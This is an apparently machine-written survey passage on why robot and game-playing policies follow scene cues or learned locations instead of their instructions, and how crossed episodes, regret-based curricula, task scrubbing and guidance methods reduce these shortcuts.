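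CAST needs a policy that can already carry out the new instruction for a few steps. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by borrowing actions from other demonstrations. Suppose the robot has seen the yellow cube go on the yellow plate and the green cube on the green plate, but never the yellow cube on the green plate. The paper's method, CRAFT, takes an image from the first demonstration and changes the instruction to name the green plate. The correct movement for that image is unknown, but the second demonstration shows how to place something on the green plate.

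The network uses the image and text to represent the skill the robot needs now, and the image alone to represent the situation. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the situation representation from the real green-plate demonstration, and trains the network to predict the real demonstration's movement from them. Across three vision-language-action models and two simulated benchmarks, this improved success on combinations missing from the demonstrations, while success on familiar combinations stayed high.

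Reinforcement learning makes crossed episodes easier to produce because the designer doesn't need to know the correct movements. They can save a starting situation, change the instruction and let the policy try. But the reward has to be correct in these episodes, and the policy has to succeed in some of them by chance before it can learn from them.

### How many crossed episodes are enough

In the example with the mug and the plate, crossing about 2% of the episodes left most of the camera's information about the target intact. But in CoinRun, where the proxy was to run right and ignore the coin, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test levels. Placing it at random in more of the training levels helped further. Apparently training can make an agent rely less on a cue that still predicts reward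 well, as long as the exceptions reduce the agent's reward enough to affect training.

The same researchers tried a different kind of variety in a maze where the cheese was at first always in the top-right corner. They then let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent improved as the region grew, but it kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner always ends up close to the cheese and loses little. An agent may therefore learn less from small deviations in every level than from large ones in a few, though no experiment has compared the two in the same game.

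The 2% threshold doesn't hold in every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze needed about 10% distinguishing levels before it stopped heading for the usual corner. A game of collecting keys to open chests also required about 10%. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

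They also tested training methods that look for the rare levels. These methods use regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return that the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, but close to zero regret when the cheese is in the corner, however many such levels it sees. An algorithm that selects levels for high regret will therefore find the ones that distinguish the cheese from the corner, without anyone having to say what the proxy is.

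In theory, this removes the problem. A policy that can see the whole level could do as well as possible in every level, so its largest regret could be zero. If training brings the largest regret down to $\varepsilon$, the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, however rare that level was in training, whereas ordinary training limits only the average loss.

The practical versions keep a store of levels and train on those with the highest estimated regret. One, robust prioritized level replay, can reuse only the levels it has drawn. Another, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed, and some worked with fewer. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing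 level in 100,000.

A designer usually can't compute regret and has to estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent rarely did well in them by luck, and the estimated regret was too low. If none of the original levels are distinguishing, ACCEL can succeed only if its changes can create some that are.

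None of these agents received instructions, but the idea carries over to crossed episodes. A policy that fetches the mug whenever it sees a certain room will have high regret when told to fetch the banana there, so the algorithm should choose that combination more often. With a text-based reward, though, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the scorer. Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts only 0.03 below successful ones, so the algorithm would treat the episode as already mastered and discard it.

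### What more words add

The number of tasks does matter when the agent can't infer the task from the scene. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room. Each episode had two objects in random places and an instruction such as "find a pencil". Choosing the wrong object ended the episode with no reward, so the agent couldn't try both.

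The agent generalized well to some new combinations of familiar words. After learning to find all the objects and lift some of them, it could lift the others on request with nearly perfect accuracy. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray as instructed more than 90% of the time, although it had only practised lifting those objects.

Negation was harder. The agent learned to find every object by name but practised negated instructions, such as "find a not box", with only some of them. The researchers then tested it on negated instructions for the rest.

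| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on training instructions | Accuracy on new negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects in the room, guessing succeeds 50% of the time. The agent trained on six words scored below that, so more often than not it went to the object it was supposed to avoid. It had followed all its training instructions perfectly, so it wasn't ignoring the text. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other training objects. It could memorize six cases, but with a hundred, a general rule was presumably easier to learn than memorizing them all.

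Variety in what the agent saw also helped. In a smaller version of the putting task, accuracy on new instructions was 63% in the 3D room and 40% in a flat grid viewed from above. Centring the view of the grid on the agent raised accuracy there to 60%. In another test, a network that picked out objects by colour and shape from a single still image was right 80% of the time on new combinations, while an agent that could move around and look was right every time. Changes of viewpoint helped here because they happened within each task, whereas in the experiment with ten viewpoints, each viewpoint belonged to a single task and so identified it.

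### When a model chooses tasks to fit the scene

A designer who wants thousands of tasks will probably have a model write them. The obvious way is to show the model a scene and ask what the agent could do there, as the SIMA Team did with Gemini. This avoids impossible tasks, but if the model usually suggests the same task in similar scenes, this method restores the link between scene and instruction that the variety of tasks was supposed to break.

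Limiting tasks to those feasible in a scene doesn't by itself let an agent infer its task from the scene. If the agent could gather berries, light a fire or fight a wolf in the same place, it still has to read its instruction.

Some systems organize practice in a way that strengthens this link. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests methods for agents to improve themselves in video games. In one method, the agent proposes tasks and then practises each from the state in which it first completed that task, after a few random button presses. It then trains on its successful attempts. Unless several tasks share a starting state, an agent could learn to recognize the state and repeat what worked there.

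*Find Something You Can't Do* shows both the problem and a possible remedy. In this work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm practise for hours without resetting the table after each attempt. A model looks at the table and determines which of eight fixed tasks are feasible. The system then picks one at random, favouring those that have recently gone badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the recent success rate on task $i$ and $F(z)$ is the set of tasks feasible in scene $z$, the probability of choosing a feasible task is

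$$P(i\mid z)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in F(z)}w_j},\qquad w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i),$$

and an infeasible task has probability zero. When only one task is feasible, it has probability 1, however well the robot already does it. The tasks include putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out again. If those were the only two, the position of the cube would always determine the instruction, and the robot could alternate between them forever without reading.

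When several tasks are feasible, the weighting works against a scene shortcut. Suppose three tasks are possible and the robot always does the first, whatever its instruction. Its success rates approach 100%, 0% and 0%. With $\epsilon=0.05$ (an invented value), the weights are 0.05, 1 and 1, so the system asks for the first task only 2% of the time and the habit is rarely rewarded. If the system chose tasks uniformly, the habit would succeed a third of the time. The weighting therefore resembles selection by regret but takes less computation. However, it tracks each task's success across all scenes, so it can miss a task that the robot does well in the task's usual surroundings and ignores elsewhere. Practice raised the arm's success rate on the eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by humans, but that figure doesn't show whether the arm became better at following instructions.

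Another remedy is to ask for several tasks at once. *RoboCurate* (2026), which generates synthetic training data for robots, has a model write five different tasks for each pictured scene. If the five are equally common and need different movements, a policy that ignores the text can succeed at most 20% of the time.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the comparison policy that Glossop and colleagues trained without alternative instructions. A model also wrote this policy's labels in varied language, but they described only what the robot had done in each place. The researchers report that the policy largely ignored language and fell back on generic navigation. Being able to predict the instruction from the scene may not fully explain this, because judges found only about 60% of the labels accurate, and a policy gains less from using labels that are often wrong. But the alternative instructions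 were about 70% accurate, and adding them still helped a great deal.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly automatically generated tasks depend on their scenes, though this would be easy to do before training a policy. Researchers could train a classifier, like the one that predicted LIBERO's instructions from single frames, to predict each task from its first image, counting different wordings of the same task as one. Its accuracy would roughly equal the success rate a policy could reach without using the instructions.

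## Why a network can prefer the scene to the instruction

Crossed episodes make the instruction a better guide to the task than any cue in the scene, but a network may still rely on the cue if it is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They studied how models come to over-rely on features that are more available but less predictive, and found that changing a feature's availability can strengthen this bias.

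A background colour is easy to extract because it covers much of the image. To use the word "mug", a network has to connect it to one region of the image and then to a movement towards that region.

### How an easy cue slows the learning of a better one

Suppose a policy has to choose between a mug and a plate. Write $x_c=1$ if the background suggests the mug and $x_c=-1$ if it suggests the plate, and define $x_\ell$ in the same way for the object that the instruction names. The policy computes a score

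$$z=w_c\,x_c+s\,w_\ell\,x_\ell$$

and is more likely to choose the mug when the score is positive. Training adjusts the two weights, $w_c$ and $w_\ell$, which start at zero. The fixed number $s$ represents the availability of the instruction. Let it be 0.1, compared with 1 for the background.

With the standard loss for a choice between two options, each update to a weight is proportional to the strength of its input and to the probability the policy gives to the wrong object. If the background and the instruction always agree, $w_\ell$ grows a tenth as fast as $w_c$ because its input is a tenth as strong. The score then multiplies $w_\ell$ by that input of 0.1, so the instruction contributes only 1% as much as the background, however long training lasts. In a crossed episode, the policy therefore follows the background.

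Now suppose 2% of the training episodes are crossed, so the background is right 98% of the time and the instruction is always right. At first the policy's average error is 0.5. It soon learns to assign a probability of about 98% to the object that the background suggests, which reduces the average error to $2\times0.98\times0.02\approx0.04$. Updates to the instruction's weight are then about a thirteenth of their original size. In this simple model the policy would eventually learn to follow the instruction, but if training stops before then, it will still follow the background.

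Pezeshki and colleagues called this effect gradient starvation in 2021, after the gradient, the error signal that training uses to adjust the weights. As Brown and Young summarize it, easily learned features dominate the updates and suppress the learning of other informative features. They also cite work suggesting that much longer training might overcome such effects.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, describes a related tendency that researchers often call simplicity bias. When easy features are enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn those instead of the features that define the object.

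In VLAs, the instruction may also have too little influence on the action because it makes up a small share of the input. Fang and colleagues point out that an instruction typically takes up dozens of tokens, the units that a model processes, while the images take up hundreds or thousands.

### The same demonstrations, different shortcuts

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that different VLAs trained on the same demonstrations differ in their use of shortcuts, so the data alone does not determine whether a policy takes one. The researchers trained VLAs on two tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the camera positions. In this crossed test, they counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position paired with that camera position in training than to the correct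 one.

At the largest difference between viewpoints, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ took the shortcut in 99% and 100% of crossed episodes. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. To test how much this depended on the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA, the researchers swapped SmolVLA's backbone and kept the rest of its design. An earlier version of the same backbone raised the shortcut rate to 45%. PaliGemma, the backbone of $\pi_0$, made SmolVLA more prone to the shortcut than any other backbone they tried. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general benchmarks, but SmolVLA with this backbone took the shortcut often and rarely succeeded. Neither size nor general benchmark performance predicted which policies would resist the cue.

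A policy that doesn't follow the cue may still not follow its instruction. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed episodes, compared with 62% when the camera matched the task, and most of the time it failed in some way other than following the cue.

Earlier training on robot data can also affect whether a network follows the scene. SmolVLA's action component, which turns the backbone's output into movements, normally starts with such training. The researchers also tested a copy with an action component that started from random weights. In a second simulated environment, a brown background went with placing a cube on the left and a white one with placing it on the right. The copy followed the background in every crossed episode, while the ordinary SmolVLA never did. This gives some support to training on many tasks, but $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ also had broad robot training, and they followed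 the background every time.

### Where the cue enters the network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the network. Let $h$ be the network's final representation of the action it is about to output in a crossed episode. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average representation in familiar episodes with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average in familiar episodes with the same camera position. The "action margin" is

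$$m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|}.$$

The action margin is positive when the planned action is more like the action associated with the camera position, and negative when it is more like the instructed one. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin closely tracked the shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83). Researchers can compute it without running the robot.

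The team then took $\pi_0$, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA variant with the earlier backbone, blocked information from flowing from one input to the action at one layer at a time, and recorded how the margin changed. In the early layers, the images pushed the action towards the cue. In later layers of SmolVLA, the text pushed it back towards the instructed task, but in the models prone to the shortcut, the text did this only weakly or even pushed the action further from the task. So SmolVLA had picked up the cue too, and differed from those models mainly in how well the text corrected for it.

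### Task scrubbing

This finding led Gerigk and colleagues to a training method called task scrubbing, which makes the cue harder to use. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the network's visual features. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but the training signal changes sign before it reaches the visual part of the network, which therefore learns to increase it. The visual features that identify each task keep changing, while the text stays the same, so the text becomes the easier guide to the task.

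The table shows results at the largest viewpoint difference, before and after the researchers added scrubbing. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed | Success, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, earlier backbone | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
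| $\pi_0$ | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

With $\pi_{0.5}$, scrubbing worked in two of the three runs. In the third, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%.

The method also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, left placements had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, while right placements had a green cup and no towel. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, SmolVLA with the earlier backbone followed the cues in every trial. After scrubbing, it succeeded in every one.

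Scrubbing doesn't delete the cue, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features after training. Directly penalizing the network's attention to images raised the text's share of influence over the choice of task to more than 90%, by the researchers' measure, but $\pi_0$ still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 79%. The imbalance between image and text tokens is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

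Gerigk and colleagues tested scrubbing only on pairs of tasks, so nobody knows how well it would work on a policy with thousands of tasks. Scrubbing also needs a task label for every episode. The researchers chose $w$ partly by checking success on crossed episodes, which a designer can't do without knowing which cue to cross.

### Goals learned first

A network's earlier training can also affect which features it uses later. The clearest evidence comes from Brown and Young's 108 maze agents, which usually favoured shape over colour and kept early goals through later training. The agents saw only images and took no instructions. Of all the shapes and colours they trained on, crosses influenced their later choices most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least.

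An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier one also interfered with learning the later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its features. Each update contains the factor $1-\tau v$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$.

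Suppose this limit is 1, all features are equally easy to learn, and all start at zero. Training on the red diamond raises red and diamonds to 0.5 each. The red cross then starts at 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.5, divided equally between red and crosses. Red ends at 0.75 and crosses at 0.25, while diamonds stay at 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers their value. Training on the red cross alone would have given crosses 0.5.

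The order of the stages probably explains only a small part of the agents' behaviour, since a version of the model that left out the order fitted their choices almost as well. A version that used only the last stage fitted much worse.

Arbitrary details can affect which features are easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simpler version of that maze. In the original test, most of them also chose the gem. But yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect it through either colour channel. When the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between them, although their training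 had differed only in its random seed. Brown and Young used one seed per training sequence, so some of the differences between their agents may be due to chance.

VLAs also train in stages, first on images and text, then on robot data, and often on a narrow set of tasks at the end. If early learning has a similar effect on them, a policy that first learns to act on the scene may be slow to learn from instructions later, because it can already predict most of the demonstrator's actions from the scene. In that case, including crossed episodes from the start would be better than adding them at the end. The maze experiments can't test this because their agents had no text to learn from.

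### Two corrections that add no tasks

Researchers have also improved VLAs by changing the training objective or the final action. Lian and colleagues based the objective of their model, LangForce, on the identity

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}=\frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}.$$

The left side compares how probable the action is with and without the instruction. The right side measures how much better an observer who can see the scene can guess the instruction after also seeing the action. Increasing this quantity should discourage actions that the scene alone would predict.

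LangForce raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Its change in architecture alone raised success only to 57.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from the objective. In a real scene with four kinds of vegetable, success at picking and placing them rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

In theory, the objective can't help where the scene fully determines the instruction, because the observer can already infer the instruction from the scene and actions add no information about it. Lian and colleagues regard collecting more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution, but note that shortcuts can still arise with broader data whenever training can exploit a local link between scene and task.

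Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{no text}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{text}}-a_{\text{no text}}).$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the original action, and the researchers used $\omega=1.5$ for $\pi_{0.5}$. They tested it on LIBERO-CF, where robots receive new instructions in familiar scenes.

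| $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-CF | Touched the named object | Completed the named task |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| Guidance, same model with the text removed | 40.5% | 16.8% |
| Guidance, separate model trained without text | 46.3% | 21.7% |

Guidance can only amplify an effect that the text already has. OpenVLA-OFT, which mostly ignores its instructions, touched the named object in only 11.3% of attempts even with the better version of guidance. Guidance can also make a policy worse at familiar tasks. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without a separate model on $\pi_{0.5}$, and success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%.

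LangForce and Counterfactual Action Guidance both improved results without new tasks, and Gerigk and colleagues' policies differed widely despite training on the same data. The mix of tasks is therefore only one cause of scene shortcuts. The backbone, earlier training and the training objective also matter, so two designers could train on the same thousand tasks and get policies that differ greatly in how well they follow instructions.

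### Two tests of SmolVLA

SmolVLA resisted the viewpoint cue in Gerigk and colleagues' test, but it followed the scene rather than the instruction when Zhang and colleagues gave it new instructions in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes. In 167 of 200 episodes, its gripper first closed at the location associated with the scene's original task. It never closed first on the object the instruction named.

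The two tests used different cues. Gerigk and colleagues changed the camera position, while Zhang and colleagues kept it the same and used scenes whose whole arrangement of objects had been paired with a different task in training. A policy may follow one cue but not another, as SmolVLA did on Gerigk and colleagues' real robot. It never took the shortcut when cup colour was the only cue, but it did so in 27.5% of crossed trials when the towel was also a cue.

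The two tests also differ in what counts as success. In the viewpoint test, the bowl stayed in its usual position for each instruction, so a policy could succeed by remembering where to go. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the named object was not where the robot had learned to pick it up, so remembering that place would not have helped. SmolVLA still went there in 30 of the 33 episodes in which it did not follow the scene.

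## Following an instruction while misreading what it refers to

Suppose the agent in a version of CoinRun receives one of two instructions, "get the coin" or "hit the switch". Every training level contains both objects, with the coin at the right-hand end and the switch at the top of a ladder. The agent may learn to run right when told to get the coin and climb when told to hit the switch, yet take "coin" to mean the right-hand end of the level. It would then run past a coin placed anywhere else.

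An agent can respond to its instruction and still have a proxy goal. If it has learned an instruction shortcut, it responds with a habit from training, such as going to a familiar location, instead of seeking the thing the instruction names. Swapping the instruction would expose a policy that ignores text, but it wouldn't expose this shortcut while the objects stay in their usual places, because the agent's behaviour would still change correctly.

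Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write the two possibilities as

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big).$$

In the grounded policy, $r(\ell)$ is what the instruction refers to, and $g$ finds it in the scene $s$. In the lookup policy, $k(\ell)$ is the most similar instruction from training, and the policy repeats the behaviour paired with it. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both policies behave the same way, so more levels of that kind can't distinguish them.

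In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained a CoinRun policy to imitate 500 expert runs, all with the coin at the far right and the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin." When the researchers moved the coin, the policy often missed it. The instruction was always the same, so reading it couldn't improve the policy's imitation, and the experiment doesn't test training on many goals. It does show that a clear instruction doesn't by itself determine which goal a policy learns.

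The researchers got better results when they conveyed the text to the policy through scores of the image. CLIP scores how well the current screen matches the sentence, and the policy receives the total score it still has to collect. The score tends to rise as the agent approaches the coin, wherever the coin is. With a version of CLIP tuned on the game, this policy reached 72% of an expert's success rate on levels with moved coins.

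### Object names that mean places

The same confusion occurs in robot policies trained on many instructions. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, found it in four vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained on LIBERO-Object. The target is in the centre of the scene in five of that suite's ten tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. The robots still picked up the task's original target in 86% to 99% of trials, although the instruction usually named a different object.

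Li then gave the correct names but moved the targets. All four models scored zero. The arm went to the target's old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

These learned places can be combined. Li gave $\pi_0$ 20 new tasks, each pairing a familiar pick-up with a familiar destination from another task, and it succeeded 9% of the time. Li then averaged the network's internal representation of the text over demonstrations of each source task, giving $\mathcal T^1$ and $\mathcal T^2$, and changed the text representation $h$ during the new task to

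$$h+(1-2\alpha)(\mathcal T^1-\mathcal T^2),$$

with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. This pushes the policy towards the task with the right pick-up at the start and towards the task with the right destination at the end. Success rose to 83%, so $\pi_0$ had most of the movements it needed.

One of the new tasks was to put orange juice on the stove. The juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle was elsewhere within reach. When Li used the words and representation from the wine-bottle task, the robot picked up the juice, so for this policy "wine bottle" meant something like "the thing in the wine bottle's place".

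In nine trials with $\pi_{0.5}$, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot adjusted to the shift but went for the object near the target's old place instead of the one named. The robot used vision to guide its grasp after matching the instruction to the wrong object, so the policies aren't simply replaying fixed coordinates.

### Moving the object and changing the request

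A robot that returns to the target's old place might be responding to either the scene or the instruction. Zhang and colleagues used two tests on five LIBERO-Object tasks to distinguish these explanations. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a fumbled grasp didn't count as a wrong choice.

One test swapped the named object with another and kept the instruction. The other kept the scene but named a different object. It used only cases with three distinct places: the usual target's location, the newly named object's current location, and the place where that object had stood in its own training task. A policy following the scene should go to the usual target, while one with an instruction shortcut should go to the named object's old location.

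| Policy | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: usual target's place | New request: named object's old place | New request: named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
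| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

Five of the six models look the same when only the object moves. Given the new request, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA follow the scene, while the three $\pi$ models respond to the new name but go to the wrong place. A benchmark that counted only successes would give all six nearly the same score on the new-request test.

### Finding the object without reaching for it

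$\pi_{0.5}$ was the only model that sometimes reached the moved object, so Zhang and colleagues examined its internal computations. These models divide an image into patches and an instruction into tokens, and "attention" determines how much information each token takes from the patches and other tokens. They measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each patch.

Moving a wine bottle raised the share of this attention on the bottle's new position from 0% to 30% in $\pi_{0.5}$. Across nine moved objects, the name's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average. Attention to the object was only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named something else, so the effect depended on the word. In $\pi_0$, attention to the named object was slightly below average. $\pi_{0.5}$ could apparently connect the name to the moved object, but its arm mostly went to the object's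 old position.

The instruction can influence the robot's action by two routes. Information from it can pass through the image tokens to the action tokens, a route Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, or it can pass to the action tokens directly. The team blocked each route in 200 episodes with moved objects. They didn't count reaches to moved objects that stood where other tasks had their targets, since habit could explain those reaches.

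| Route blocked in $\pi_{0.5}$ | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because the last column includes the objects that the stricter count excludes.

The grounding pathway was therefore already helping the arm find moved objects, and the direct pathway was working against it. Blocking the direct pathway made no difference in $\pi_0$, which didn't connect names to moved objects. With both pathways blocked in $\pi_{0.5}$, no instruction could reach the action, yet the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 episodes, so some of the pull towards that place must come from the scene.

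In a further test, using a scene with moved orange juice, the researchers blocked the grounding pathway and let the action tokens read an instruction for a second object through the direct pathway. The gripper closed at the second object's old position in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the action tokens had no instruction.

In the original scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the named object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct pathway blocked. Finding the object and remembering where it is lead to the same movement in those scenes, so success in training doesn't show which one controls the arm.

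### Why a stronger instruction can make things worse

Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, amplifies the difference between the actions a policy produces with and without its instruction. This should help when the instruction affects the actions correctly but too weakly. If the policy has learned an instruction shortcut, the method can also strengthen the wrong effect.

Suppose positive numbers mean movement towards the moved object and negative numbers mean movement towards its old place. Without text, the policy would do neither, which gives a value of 0. The grounding pathway adds 1 and the direct pathway adds −2, for a total of −1. Multiplying the effect of the whole instruction by 1.5 gives −1.5, which sends the arm more firmly to the old place. These numbers are invented, and the effects in a real network may not add up so neatly.

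Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance, treats the routes separately. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. Let $v$ be one such adjustment, $v_g$ the part that disappears when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the action tokens can't read the instruction. The method replaces $v$ with

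$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d.$$

The researchers used $a=5$ and $b=1$. In the example, this gives $-1+5\times1-1\times(-2)=6$, a strong movement towards the object. The method needs no retraining and no information about where the object is, but it makes each query to the model about 50% slower.

| $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Object with moved targets | Reached the target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
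| No guidance | 22.0% | 16.6% |
| Guidance on the whole instruction | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | 52.6% | 40.8% |

With whole-instruction guidance, the gripper reached for the moved alphabet soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. It mostly closed on the butter, which had taken the soup's old place. Pathway-Separated Guidance lowered success on the original tasks only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

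Zhang and colleagues chose the two weights partly on tasks that also appear in these results. On episodes whose tasks and starting states were not used to choose the weights, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%, so most of the improvement in reaching remains. But even with guidance, the robot fails more often than it succeeds when the target has moved.

### Removing the regularities in the layout

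These tests change the scene or the instruction only after training. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) also varied how predictable the layout was during training. Their simulated table usually held five objects (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker), and the instruction specified which one to grasp. In the first version, each object stayed within its own small region. The researchers then enlarged the regions and finally placed the objects anywhere on the table. They trained and tested SmolVLA separately on each version.

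| Placement | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Increasing the fully random training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations didn't help. Success was then 1%.

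Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policy kept its grasping skill but lost track of which object to grasp. The fully random results support this only in part. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA still grasped it only 15% of the time. Much of the fall from 90% to 2% must therefore come from trouble reaching and grasping at unfamiliar positions, or finding objects at all.

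Another of their experiments gives better evidence of misreading. They went back to small regions but let each object appear in three of the five during training, then tested it in the other two. Every object and region was familiar, and only the pairings were new. Success fell from 44% to 0%, and the share of episodes in which the gripper ended near the named object fell from 100% to 2%. The robot still grasped something in 31% of episodes.

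### Would a more exact sentence help?

If the agent misunderstands "get the coin", one natural response is to describe the task better. Starace argued for this approach in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. In the thesis, a goal misgeneralizes if an agent told to do task $c_1$ is better at some other task $c_2$:

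$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_2}]>\mathbb E_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_1}],$$

where $M$ measures how well the agent does each task. An agent that is told to get the coin, but is better at reaching the end of the level, fits this definition.

Starace treats a reward as a crude language for telling an agent what to do. The designer has a task $N$ in mind and expresses it in some language, which usually loses information. If several tasks fit the same expression, the agent may learn the wrong one. A reward is just a number, while a sentence can state conditions and relations, so Starace expects

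$$H(N_{\text{reward}})<H(N_{\text{sentence}})\le H(N),$$

where $H$ is entropy, used here as a measure of how much information each expression carries. Richer wording should then leave less room for confusion. The thesis presents this as a hypothesis. The agents in its demonstrations receive short commands such as "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb".

The uncertainty about the task that remains after someone reads the sentence, $H(N\mid N_{\text{sentence}})$, measures ambiguity better than the entropy of the wording does, because paraphrases can raise the entropy of the wording without making the task any clearer.

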